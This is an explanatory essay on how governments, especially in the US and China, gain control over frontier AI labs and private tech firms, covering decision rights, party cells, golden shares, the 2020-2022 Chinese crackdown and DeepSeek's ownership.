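# How states take control of frontier AI firms, and what it means for safety

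## What does it mean for a state to capture an AI firm?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which supply computing power, or "compute". It produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Private investors own most of these labs, and for most of their history the labs' own managers chose what to build, when to release it and whom to sell it to.

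Governments now want a say in those choices. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, argues that frontier models could matter for cyber operations, biological risk, intelligence, military planning and economic management. It also argues that the labs themselves have strengthened the state's case. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. A company that does this has conceded that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch, and a government can then reasonably ask why a company should decide which ones.

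Armed forces also worry that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what they are able to do, a problem that *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls supplier boundary control. Countries without their own lab are even more exposed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a strategic asset that other states depend on but that the host state controls and may withdraw. These are serious reasons, and a government that acts on them is not necessarily doing harm. It also does not have to buy or seize anything. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and concludes that governments want to control the strategic applications rather than own the underlying science.

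### Capture, regulation and nationalisation

A state has captured an AI firm when its government can regularly get its way on important decisions over the firm's objection, by means other than general, public and reviewable rules. This definition excludes a single favour or a single dispute that the firm loses. It also excludes persuasion, regulation through such rules, and the many cases in which a lab and a ministry want the same thing.

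Regulation means rules that the state publishes in advance, that apply to all firms of a kind, and that a firm can ask a court to strike down. Such rules can still be severe. A law against all training runs above a certain size, for example, would harm a lab more than most private pressure does.

Some arrangements are hard to classify. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the administration had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If the framework treats every lab alike, it resembles regulation in its reach, but outsiders cannot check whether it does, and a court has little to review while the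 text stays secret.

In hard nationalisation, the state takes legal ownership of the firm. In soft nationalisation, the firm stays in private hands while the state gains control step by step through policy tools. This process may or may not end in capture, since a government can use several tools and still lose every important dispute with the firm. The think tank R Street, in *The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence*, instead applies "soft" to equity stakes and profit-sharing, and "hard" to outright ownership. Under that definition, a state that holds no shares and takes no cut of the profits has not nationalised the firm, however much control it has.

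"State capture" usually refers to private interests gaining control over the state, whereas here it means a state gaining control over a firm. International IDEA's *State capture how to recognize and react to it* (2025) says researchers coined the term in the 1990s to describe private actors in post-communist Eastern Europe who paid officials for regulatory advantages. Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* defines it as firms' efforts to shape laws and policies to their own benefit by illicit means. In regulatory capture, an industry similarly comes to dominate the body that oversees it, though not necessarily through a crime. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology moves quickly, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

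The closest older term for a state's capture of firms is "business capture", which Yakovlev (2005) used in *Evolution of Business-State Interaction in Russia* to describe Russia's turn after the 1990s. Business groups controlled parts of the federal government as late as 1998 and 1999, but by 2003 and 2004 the state plainly dominated big business. Yakovlev attributed the problem to society's lack of control over state agencies rather than to the state's strength. Political competition pushed agencies toward public purposes when society controlled them, but without that control a well-organised agency served itself. Capture can also run in both directions within one industry. For example, an AI lab could draft the safety rules that its regulator adopts and still comply whenever the defence ministry makes a demand.

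### Six decision rights

A decision right is the power to settle one kind of choice in a firm. For an AI lab, six of them matter most:

- What to train, and with what compute. This settles which capabilities will exist at all.
- When to release a model, and whether to release it. It includes the power to hold a model back for pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body evaluates the model before the public can use it.
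- Permitted uses and customers. Labs write use restrictions, terms that forbid customers certain uses of a model, and whoever can add or strike such a term decides much of what the model does in the world.
- Staff and leadership, meaning who runs the lab and who may work there.
- Access to weights and information. A copy of the weights lets its holder run the model without the lab's knowledge. Test results and customer records are worth having too.
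- Safety standards: which dangers the lab tests for, and what result is bad enough to stop a release.

A government can hold one of these powers and have no influence over the rest, so asking whether the state has captured a lab is often too coarse. But holding one power can also give influence over others. Whoever sets the safety standard can often block a release, and whoever picks the chief executive has some influence on everything.

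A hypothetical case shows how much control a state can gain over an AI firm without owning any shares in it. Tarn is a 300-person lab owned entirely by its founders and a few private funds. It plans to release a model in March, but the trade ministry tells Tarn, and no other lab, that it needs an export licence before any foreigner uses the model. Tarn cannot reliably tell foreigners from citizens online, so it cannot release the model at all. It protests, but the ministry gives no reasons and grants the licence only in July. The ministry delayed Tarn's last two models in the same way. Meanwhile, the defence ministry, which provides 40 per cent of Tarn's revenue, wants to use the model to monitor protesters, which Tarn's terms forbid. Officials hint that the contract will lapse and that tax inspectors will visit. Tarn objects in writing but removes the term, as it did a year earlier with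 a restriction on weapons. Finally, the board picks a chief scientist whom the interior ministry distrusts, and Tarn's researchers stop receiving travel permits until the board picks someone else. This has also happened once before.

The state now holds the rights to decide Tarn's releases, its uses and customers, and its leadership. Tarn still chooses its training runs, keeps the weights on its own machines and writes its own safety tests. If parliament had instead passed a law requiring every lab to obtain a release licence, on published criteria and with an appeal to the courts, Tarn might still wait until July. But the delay would come from regulation, so the capture would cover two rights instead of three.

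### The channels

Tarn's government used an export order, a contract, travel permits and a threat. The full set of channels is not much longer.

| Channel | How it works |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The state holds shares, sometimes a golden share: a small holding with special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. |
| Presence inside the firm | People who answer to the state or ruling party work within the company, as in a party cell, a Chinese Communist Party organisation inside a firm. |
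| Licences and orders | The firm needs permission to export, release or operate. In the United States an is-informed letter, a private Commerce Department notice, tells one company that it needs an export licence. |
| Contracts | The state buys so much that it can dictate terms, including which use restrictions the lab drops. |
| Money and compute | The state supplies or withholds funding, chips, electricity or data-centre space. |
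| Control of people | The state grants or refuses travel permits, security clearances and approval of appointments. |
| Threats | Officials hold out a penalty for refusal. One American example is a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts it out of certain government work. |

None of these is capture in itself. A ministry that declines to renew a contract because it dislikes the terms is behaving like any other customer. Its refusal can amount to capture when the lab cannot survive the loss, or when the penalty extends beyond the contract, as it did with Tarn's tax inspectors. Compute may give a state the most extensive control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government that monopolised the necessary computing resources could in effect ban frontier training outside its own project. Labs would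 then lose their business even if their ownership stayed the same.

### Two accounts of how control grows

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis proposed the soft nationalisation model in 2024. They expected the US government to add one policy lever after another as worries about national security grew. They were arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness* that the government would gather frontier research into a single state project like the Manhattan Project. They thought this unlikely because companies worth more than a trillion dollars each had integrated their AI labs into the rest of their business, a takeover would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and policymakers would fear losing the American lead. Above all, they thought the government could get what it wanted by less drastic means.

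They listed thirteen sets of levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Limits on customers, for example, range from requiring the firm to disclose its largest customers, to requiring government approval of individual contracts, to making a state agency the sole distributor. State shareholding ranges from a minority stake of 10 to 25 per cent, to golden shares, to a full buyout.

Readers raised two objections at the time. The first was that the mild end of each list is ordinary oversight, which most industries live under, and that calling it "nationalisation" exaggerates it. Cheng and Katzke agreed. The second was that legal and economic obstacles would matter little once a government became truly frightened of superintelligence. They replied that ownership and control are different, and that a government which already controls the uses it cares about gains little from owning the rest. That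 seems right for the present, but it is less convincing for a real emergency, where nobody has evidence either way.

The Cairo Review's account, written two years later, arranges the levers in sequence. The first stage is visibility, which includes reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, which includes government access to training runs, approval requirements for certain releases, lists of approved users and limits on releasing weights. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development work, labs that depend on military and intelligence purchases, and government direction of computing capacity. Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or after a crisis. The state's decision rights therefore begin with information, extend to releases and customers, and finally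 include some control over compute and uses.

The order is better read as a ranking by depth of capture than as a sequence in time. By the Cairo Review's own account, Anthropic's Claude models were used in classified government settings before the dispute of early 2026, and so before Washington had any regular say over model releases.

The central claim of the 2024 forecast has held up well. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*. By July, CNBC's sources were saying that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, which the labs had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that it approves releases, according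 to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Government ownership of the labs lagged far behind. In October, the president still said only that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, in an interview covered by Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The forecast was less accurate about how control would develop. Cheng and Katzke expected pressure to build progressively. Instead, the one binding federal rule aimed at frontier development, a 2023 order that made companies share safety-test results, was gone by early 2025, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* found very little government oversight that July. Control then returned within a few months in 2026, in a less formal way than the 2024 list suggested. Most of the levers on that list were formal requirements modelled on existing regulators.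 In 2026 officials relied on requests, an unpublished framework and, in the Cairo Review's account of one model's restriction, a process that agencies, labs and a cloud provider improvised. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

None of the thirteen sets of levers covers punishing a lab that refuses a government demand. The deployment and use levers all let the state monitor, license or forbid what a model does. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon instead wanted the lab to lift its ban on certain military uses.

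### Obedience and agreement look alike

The definition of capture depends on whether the firm objects, but a firm that expects to lose may never object. Outsiders can't tell whether a firm that does what the state wants without being asked is giving in early or agrees with the state.

Yakovlev described how this worked in Russian cities in the 1990s. Taxes were so high and so badly administered that nearly every private firm evaded them, so the authorities could lawfully penalise any firm at any time. The average firm was therefore ready to meet any request, such as money for a cathedral, for a municipal holiday, or a "voluntary contribution" to an organisation of the mayor's choosing. Officials did not have to threaten anyone, and the payments would have appeared in the firms' accounts as donations.

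American labs in 2026 present a milder version of this problem, since it is hard to tell whether they are yielding to the government or acting by choice. The June order is voluntary, yet the Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access to their models. OpenAI restricted access to its GPT-5.6 model after the administration asked it to, but it already ran a programme, Daybreak, that limited who could use its cybersecurity model, so it may have done roughly what it would have done anyway. Open refusals are not much easier to interpret. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leaves open whether Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand on principle, for commercial positioning or because it wanted to bargain.

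Some evidence can help distinguish capture from willing cooperation. The best is a recorded objection followed by compliance, as with Tarn's letter to the defence ministry. A change in a lab's conduct soon after a threat, with no new technical or commercial reason, is also some evidence of capture, and it is stronger if labs that weren't threatened carried on as before. So is a return to the lab's old policy once the pressure lifts. Closeness to the government proves very little, because a lab's founders may be sincere patriots or may want the contract.

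Public disputes between AI firms and states give a skewed picture of capture, because they occur when a firm thought it could win or misjudged what officials would tolerate. The most thoroughly captured firms may have no public disputes at all. But silence doesn't prove capture, since a firm that is content to supply the state has no reason to object. In countries where firms rarely dare to object in public, outsiders can often establish that the state has the means to overrule a lab, but much less often that it has used them.

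## How does the Chinese party-state control private technology firms?

Private companies account for more than 90 per cent of all Chinese businesses and a similar share of firms in the core digital economy, according to *What's been fueling China's private sector since 2025?* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN. The Chinese Communist Party had nearly 101.3 million members at the end of 2025, according to EHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026). The party is separate from the government, with its own rules, offices and investigators, but it picks senior government officials and sets government policy. The two together are usually called the "party-state".

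The party-state controls private firms from inside, through party cells and small shareholdings, and from outside, through regulators, party investigators and private warnings. An authoritarian government doesn't need a board seat to overrule a company, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, observed in *The Chinese Government’s Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector*. Foreign critics still write mostly about the inside channels, perhaps because a board seat is easier to identify than a private warning. Beijing has the power to direct firms but often lacks information about what they are doing, and party cells and shareholdings are partly a way to get it.

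### Party cells

A private company must have a party cell once it employs at least three party members, a threshold set by the party's constitution. China's Company Law has covered party organisations in firms since 1993, and the legal duty to set them up dates from a 2005 amendment, according to *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025). The company must also provide the conditions the cell needs for its activities. Three members make a branch, about 50 a general branch and about 100 a full committee. English-language writers tend to call all of these "committees", which can make a branch of a few employees sound like a second board.

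The party constitution gives these bodies much more power in state-owned firms than in private ones. In a state-owned firm, the party organisation discusses and decides major matters. In a private firm, it guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League, and promotes the company's "healthy development". These powers don't include a vote on products or budgets. But as USCC notes, neither the party constitution nor the Company Law limits what a cell may do, so its influence depends on who belongs to it and how much the wider party cares about the firm.

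The members of a party cell are ordinary employees who belong to the party, and the secretary is often a senior manager. At ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, the party secretary in the late 2010s was also a company vice-president. A manager in this position answers to both the chief executive and the party organisation above the cell. In a small firm the secretary may be the owner, which makes it hard to tell who is supervising whom.

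USCC describes three functions of party cells: overseeing appointments and management decisions, running political education, and monitoring employees, for example to report corruption. Von Carnap adds that cells sometimes open the way to state capital. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Communist Party's Private Sector Push* (2021), an opinion piece co-written by a business-school academic, gives a much milder account, in which cells take no part in daily management and owners value them as a sign of political legitimacy, a source of early policy news and a help in recruiting ambitious staff. Sixth Tone is state-owned, so a benign account is to be expected. However, it also concedes that family firms dislike party-building because a cell may weaken the family's control, which suggests that cells do more than run study sessions.

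In 2015 the party began telling state-owned firms to write the party organisation into their corporate charters, for instance by having the board consult it before major decisions. It gave private firms no such instruction. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) tests how far party cells have gained formal power by examining the charters of China's listed companies from 2015 to 2018. Nearly 90 per cent of state-owned firms adopted the change, as did almost 6 per cent of private firms, especially politically connected ones. The clauses varied considerably, and many firms adopted symbolic ones more readily than those affecting management. Because the private firms acted voluntarily, the low figure suggests that most listed private companies saw little to gain from advertising their loyalty in this way, but it doesn't show what they would have done under orders.

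### How many firms have a party cell?

Published figures for the share of private firms with a party organisation range from about 5 per cent to nearly all. Most come from the party's personnel arm, the Organisation Department, which releases statistics each summer. It counted 178,000 party organisations in private firms in 2006, according to Xinhua's *2.86M Party members work in private sector* (2007). By what must be the end of 2014, 1.6 million private firms, or 53.1 per cent, had a party organisation, according to summaries of later releases by Chinascope, a site that translates Chinese official reports. The share rose to 68 per cent by the end of 2016, according to CCAS's *CHINA-CCP*, and to 73.1 per cent a year later, according to Chinascope's *CCP Membership Approaches 90 Million*.

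These percentages can't refer to all private firms. If 1.6 million is 53.1 per cent of the total, the total is about 3 million, but China had 15.6 million private firms in 2018, according to MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector*. The Organisation Department presumably left out very small companies. It may also have counted a joint branch, shared by several small firms, once for each firm. Local officials with targets to meet had good reason to set up joint branches.

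Sources disagree about what the newest figure covers. Chinascope's *Xinhua* summary for the end of 2024 gives 1.6 million party organisations in enterprises of every kind, including state-owned ones. Von Carnap gives the same number for private companies alone in 2023, apparently by misreading the total. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) counted 29.8 million corporate enterprises at the end of 2023. If each organisation belonged to a different firm, about 5 per cent of firms would have one. This is only a rough guide, because a joint branch can cover several companies and a large company can have hundreds of cells. The e-commerce group Alibaba had 200 by 2018.

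| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | 178,000 | Party organisations in private firms | Xinhua |
| End of 2014 | 1.6 million (53.1%) | Private firms with a party organisation, of about 3 million | Chinascope |
| End of 2016 | 68% | Private firms with a cell | CCAS |
| End of 2017 | 73.1% | Private firms covered by a branch | Chinascope |
| 2018 | 48.3% | Private firms in a survey of 3,973 | MacroPolo |
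| 2019 report | 92.4% | The 500 largest private firms | MacroPolo |
| End of 2024 | 1.6 million | Party organisations in enterprises of all kinds | Chinascope |

The survey is probably the best guide to established firms. A party-led business federation runs it and has asked similar questions for decades, so its trends are more reliable than its figures for any single year. The share of firms with a party cell was 35.6 per cent in 2012, when Xi Jinping came to power, and its growth since then looks like a faster continuation of an older trend. Among firms without a cell, 84 per cent said they employed too few party members to form one. Cells are also less common where private business is strongest. In southern China, 31.5 per cent of firms had one, compared with 58.7 per cent in the north-west.

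The figures for foreign-funded firms conflict even more. An Organisation Department official claimed that 70 per cent of them had party units at the end of 2016 (Gan and Tang, 2017, *China's Communist Party makes big inroads into foreign-funded firms*). MacroPolo found a figure of 12 per cent in official data from Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city. Hangzhou may be unusual, but a gap that large suggests the two offices were counting different things.

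Experts whom von Carnap cites estimate that close to 100 per cent of large Chinese technology companies have a party cell, so having one doesn't distinguish a firm that the party controls closely from one that it mostly leaves alone.

### Golden shares

In April 2021 a state-backed internet investment fund took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. The fund paid $308,770, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Investors valued the whole group in the hundreds of billions of dollars at the time, so this was not a commercial price. The stake's formal holder is a small company that the fund owns together with entities under state media and the Beijing city government. An official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

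That official's powers went beyond those of a normal minority director. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that he had a say in strategy, investment plans and the choice and pay of top executives, and could name the person in charge of content review. Von Carnap lists similar rights for golden shares in general: appointing a director, vetoing particular decisions, censoring content and securing media licences. The company also benefits, because a platform that publishes news or video in China needs licences, and a state shareholder makes them easier to get.

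Other internet companies have comparable arrangements:

- Weibo, the social media platform, came first. A subsidiary of the same fund bought 1 per cent of an affiliate called Weimeng in April 2020, with the right to appoint one of its three directors.
- Alibaba's stake dates from January 2023 and is in Guangzhou Lujiao, a unit in its digital media business, which includes a video service and a web browser. The state holds nothing comparable in the unit that runs its main shopping sites, as far as anyone has reported.
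- Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, sold 1 per cent of a subsidiary, Shenzhen Yayue Technology, to the state fund in October 2023. Less is known about the rights attached.

The state bought all three stakes in subsidiaries that handle content or data, not in the listed parent companies. ByteDance's is in its Chinese business, which is legally separate from TikTok. In March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, at a congressional hearing whether the Chinese Communist Party controlled TikTok. The Wire China recounts that Chew answered "No" and Crenshaw then cited the golden shares. Chew was right that the stake gives Beijing no vote at TikTok. It's much less clear that this settles the question of control, since Chinese officials can put pressure on ByteDance's managers in Beijing regardless of the company's legal structure.

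Chinese law also favours state shareholders in general. A state investor may propose directors however small its stake, while a private shareholder needs a minimum holding, which a revised Company Law lowered from 3 to 1 per cent in July 2024. Managers are liable for losses of state assets, and the state has a near-veto over their transfer. USCC, borrowing a term from Lin and Milhaupt, calls these "super-control rights". They give even a small holding some legal force, which is relevant to the state fund's stake in the AI lab DeepSeek.

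Still, many companies have sought state shareholders. In the late 1990s the carmaker Chery had to sell 20 per cent of itself to a state-owned rival to get a licence to build cars. The proportion of private firms with a state shareholder rose from 9.9 per cent in 2000 to 15.3 per cent in 2019. The economist Chong-En Bai and colleagues found that firms grew faster after the state invested. So a state stake alone isn't good evidence of capture. Von Carnap also doesn't describe any case in which a golden-share director blocked a decision. Perhaps such directors rarely need to, because managers check with the regulator first.

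### The campaign of 2020–2022

The party-state's most forceful intervention in the technology industry began with Ant Group, and it didn't rely on party cells or state shareholdings. Ant was a payments and lending company controlled by Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion at a valuation of over $300 billion, which would have been the largest share sale ever. On 24 October Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Officials summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

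The regulators had a serious argument, because Ant arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of the credit on its own books, leaving banks with nearly all the risk. Draft rules of 2 November would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of joint loans, and many bank supervisors elsewhere would have wanted something similar. But the securities regulator already knew how Ant made its money when it approved the listing in October. Ma's speech also can't be the whole explanation, since an antitrust investigation of Alibaba reportedly began in July 2020 (Johnson 2023, *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*).

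In December 2020 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, pledged to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". On 10 April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic revenue, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Alibaba said it accepted the penalty sincerely.

Didi, the ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion when it listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that the internet regulator had suggested delaying the listing, and that Didi had gone ahead anyway. Two days after the listing, the regulator opened a cybersecurity review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. The following month, the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for handling personal data unlawfully, and fined its two top executives 1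 million yuan each.

Of the three cases, the Alibaba fine most closely resembles ordinary regulation. The antitrust law dated from 2008, other countries punish the same conduct, and the penalty was well within the legal maximum. Didi's case is more mixed, because the regulator cited three data laws, two of which took effect only after it had opened the review. In Ant's case, the authorities reversed an approval within days, and the company had no practical way to contest the reversal.

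Several founders stepped back during these years. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months and later gave up control of Ant. Colin Huang resigned as chairman of the shopping company Pinduoduo in March 2021, and Zhang Yiming announced in May that he would step down as ByteDance's chief executive. They gave personal or business reasons, which may have been the real ones in some cases.

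Investors lost heavily. Alibaba's market value fell from more than $800 billion in October 2020 to less than $200 billion two years later, though Covid lockdowns, rising American interest rates and stronger competitors also contributed. When Ant bought back shares in 2023, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the figure at its planned listing. According to data from the research firm IT Juzi, published by the Financial Times, the number of new start-ups fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Few people dispute that the number fell, but these figures almost certainly exaggerate the drop, because such databases often pick up companies only when they raise money, years after their founding.

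### The softening

The Politburo promised in April 2022 to support the "healthy development" of internet platforms. Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023, and that July regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, closing most of the case against it. In February 2025 Xi held a symposium for private entrepreneurs. Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, were in the audience.

China's legislature then passed the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. It was the country's first basic law on private business, and it promises private firms equal access to any sector that the state has not expressly closed. It forbids unlawful fees and fines, and it bars officials from abusing their law-enforcement powers in other regions for profit. The last rule addresses a practice that Chinese commentators call "deep-sea fishing", in which cash-strapped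 local authorities had been sending police into other provinces to seize private companies' money.

Some local governments have since tried to make the law useful. Wenzhou, which has a long tradition of private business, published compliance guidance for one-person AI companies, and China Information News (2026) quotes a founder there as saying that unclear rules had previously held him back. But the law does not bind the party. It affirms the party's leadership of the private economy and assigns party cells to provide political guidance in private firms. It also contains few specific penalties for officials who break it, so it would do little to help a company targeted by a campaign like that of 2020.

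Other kinds of control grew while the penalties eased. Alibaba and Tencent sold their golden shares during this period. The number of formal "interviews", in which regulators summon an internet company and tell it what to correct, rose from 8,608 in 2022 to 10,646 in 2023 and 11,159 in 2024, according to von Carnap. Many of those meetings must have concerned small websites, and the totals don't measure how severe they were. But the increase suggests that supervision became more routine as penalties eased.

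### A plan or a series of overcorrections?

Johnson, working largely from party documents, sees the campaign as the logical extension of a programme Xi has pursued since taking office. In a speech in January 2013, Xi blamed the Soviet collapse partly on the party's loss of ideological and organisational control, and his remedy was to restore the party's guiding role throughout society. He spent his first five years securing the party, the army and the security services, then turned increasingly to foreign affairs. He did not prepare for the crackdown on technology firms and capital markets until 2020. Johnson stresses that the aim is to harness private capital, not abolish it. He considers the party's disciplinary body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, more central to the system than party cells or regulators.

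In *High Wire* (2024), a study of Chinese antitrust, data and labour regulation of technology platforms, Angela Zhang argues that the same centralised system produces both lax regulation and crackdowns. Her model is a pyramid, with the top leadership above the agencies and the agencies above the firms. For years the leaders wanted growth, the firms lobbied well and the agencies held back. Once the leaders signalled concern, the agencies competed to look tough, and nobody below the top had much reason to restrain them. Bad news travelled up slowly, so by the time the leaders saw the damage to markets and employment, regulation had gone too far, and they reversed course.

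The softening fits Zhang's model better, since Johnson wrote in 2023 that the drive to tame the market economy was far from over, but the large penalties soon stopped. The golden shares and the rising number of interviews fit Johnson's model better. The two accounts are largely compatible, because Xi may well have wanted firmer party control throughout, while overreacting agencies determined the campaign's timing and severity. The difference matters to a company planning its next product, because a firm can adapt to a known programme much more easily than to sudden swings.

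In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) argue that China has moved from "state capitalism", in which governments use state firms and industrial policy to promote development, to "party-state capitalism", in which the party's political survival comes before growth. They point to the party-state's encroachment on markets, the blending of state and private ownership, and political demands on foreign companies. The concept captures the direction of change well, but the argument is historical and conceptual and doesn't measure how much control the party has over any given firm.

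The idea that Beijing could control companies without owning them predates the campaign. In *Beyond Ownership*, Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) compared large state-owned and private Chinese firms and found them similar in market dominance, subsidies, closeness to power and service to government policy. They found that the founder or controller of 95 of the 100 largest private firms, and of eight of the ten largest internet firms, had served in a party-state body such as a legislature or advisory congress. They concluded that the state has less control over state-owned firms, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings imply.

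But Milhaupt and Zheng explained this mainly as firms capturing the state. Large companies of both kinds grew by winning favours from officials, and a seat in a legislature helps an entrepreneur lobby and the party monitor him. Their data predate the campaign, which showed that those seats offered little protection once the leadership changed its mind.

### Is every Chinese firm an arm of the party?

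Johnson concludes that Chinese firms are "no longer private in any meaningful sense of the word". USCC makes a narrower claim, that the party-state may compel any firm, regardless of ownership, to act on its behalf. The events of 2020–2022 strongly support USCC's claim about what the state could do. Johnson's claim needs different evidence, because it implies that firms no longer have aims of their own for the state to override.

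There is good evidence that large firms yield when the state presses them. In 2018, after regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke-sharing app, its founder, Zhang Yiming, published a self-criticism that pledged loyalty to socialist values. He also promised to expand the company's content-review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. Ant's case is stronger evidence because the company had first refused to share its most valuable data. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Ant and Tencent had declined to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company with central bank backing. In September 2021, after a year of pressure that included an order to restructure, Ant's consumer-lending service began sending credit data to the central bank's own database, although this request wasn't identical to the earlier one.

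The party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection can do more than regulators can, and it works outside the ordinary legal process. Banking and securities regulators help it freeze accounts and confiscate documents. Its targets have included nominally private groups such as the property developer Wanda. According to USCC, it also appears to work with party cells in a conglomerate's subsidiaries to collect financial records. A cell that has organised only study sessions for ten years can therefore still help the party in an investigation, so evidence that most cells are passive is less reassuring than it first seems.

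Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that firms are arms of the party. Didi listed in New York against the regulator's advice. Ant and Tencent withheld their loan data for at least two years after the central bank's partner asked for it. In December 2023 the gaming regulator published draft limits on what players could spend, and Tencent and its rival NetEase lost about $80 billion of market value in a day. Within weeks the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website, and Reuters reported that the official responsible had lost his post. In this case the government gave way to the reaction of investors, whose losses it evidently cared about, rather than to defiance by the companies.

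The party-state also doesn't act as one body. In September 2021, while the national internet regulator was investigating Didi, Bloomberg reported that companies owned by the Beijing city government were considering buying a stake in the firm. Private firms have often had to form joint ventures with local state companies to enter regional markets, and central officials could not overcome the local interests that held back reform of state industry. In "deep-sea fishing", one province's police targeted another province's taxpayers. City officials may protect a Hangzhou entrepreneur whom a Beijing ministry opposes, and the entrepreneur can sometimes play one off against the other.

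Coercion is only one possible reason that firms serve national goals. According to MacroPolo, the number of China's 500 largest private firms taking part in "national strategies", such as rural development or the Belt and Road infrastructure programme, rose from 384 in 2015 to 471 in 2019. Some of those companies wanted contracts or goodwill. A firm that sells construction equipment, for example, has a commercial reason to join the Belt and Road even without pressure from a party secretary.

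The evidence supports USCC's claim much better than Johnson's. The state regularly gets its way with the largest internet companies over content, and it has overruled them on foreign listings and customer data when it chose to. Its control is most developed over content, where the internet regulator combines licences, interviews and board seats, and later wrote the content rules for chatbots. There is much less evidence that officials regularly decide what these companies build or how they organise their engineers. There is little sign that the party leadership pays any attention to most of China's millions of smaller private firms.

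Foreign governments may still find it prudent to act on the stronger claim, because they can't verify in advance which firms would comply with a secret order. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that when other countries restrict Chinese companies as agents of the party, Beijing takes the restrictions as proof of hostile intent and tightens its control further. The companies also lose foreign customers and investors, and with them part of whatever independence from Beijing they had.

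## How much control does Beijing have over China's AI labs?

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI lab, had no outside shareholders until 2026. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and spent years turning investors away. The Chinese state had its first chance to buy in during DeepSeek's first two funding rounds, in June and October 2026, but got very little of the company. The state has much stronger control over where DeepSeek's staff may go and what Chinese AI firms may sell abroad.

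### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan (more than $7 billion), of which the government supplied about 2 per cent. That share, roughly 1 billion yuan, came from the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for backing the sector. According to TrendForce, Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. A month before the round, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) had said that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the Chinese government. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) noted that many people had expected a different state fund, the chip industry's "Big Fund", to lead the round.

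Every outside investor in DeepSeek except the national AI fund entered through a limited partnership, whose managing partner votes the shares. That partner is a small company 99 per cent owned by Liang, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. Tencent and the others own part of DeepSeek and share in the profits but have no vote. They do receive financial information and priority in later funding rounds. The national AI fund bought its shares directly, so it can vote them, and it reportedly accepted no lock-up period barring it from selling them.

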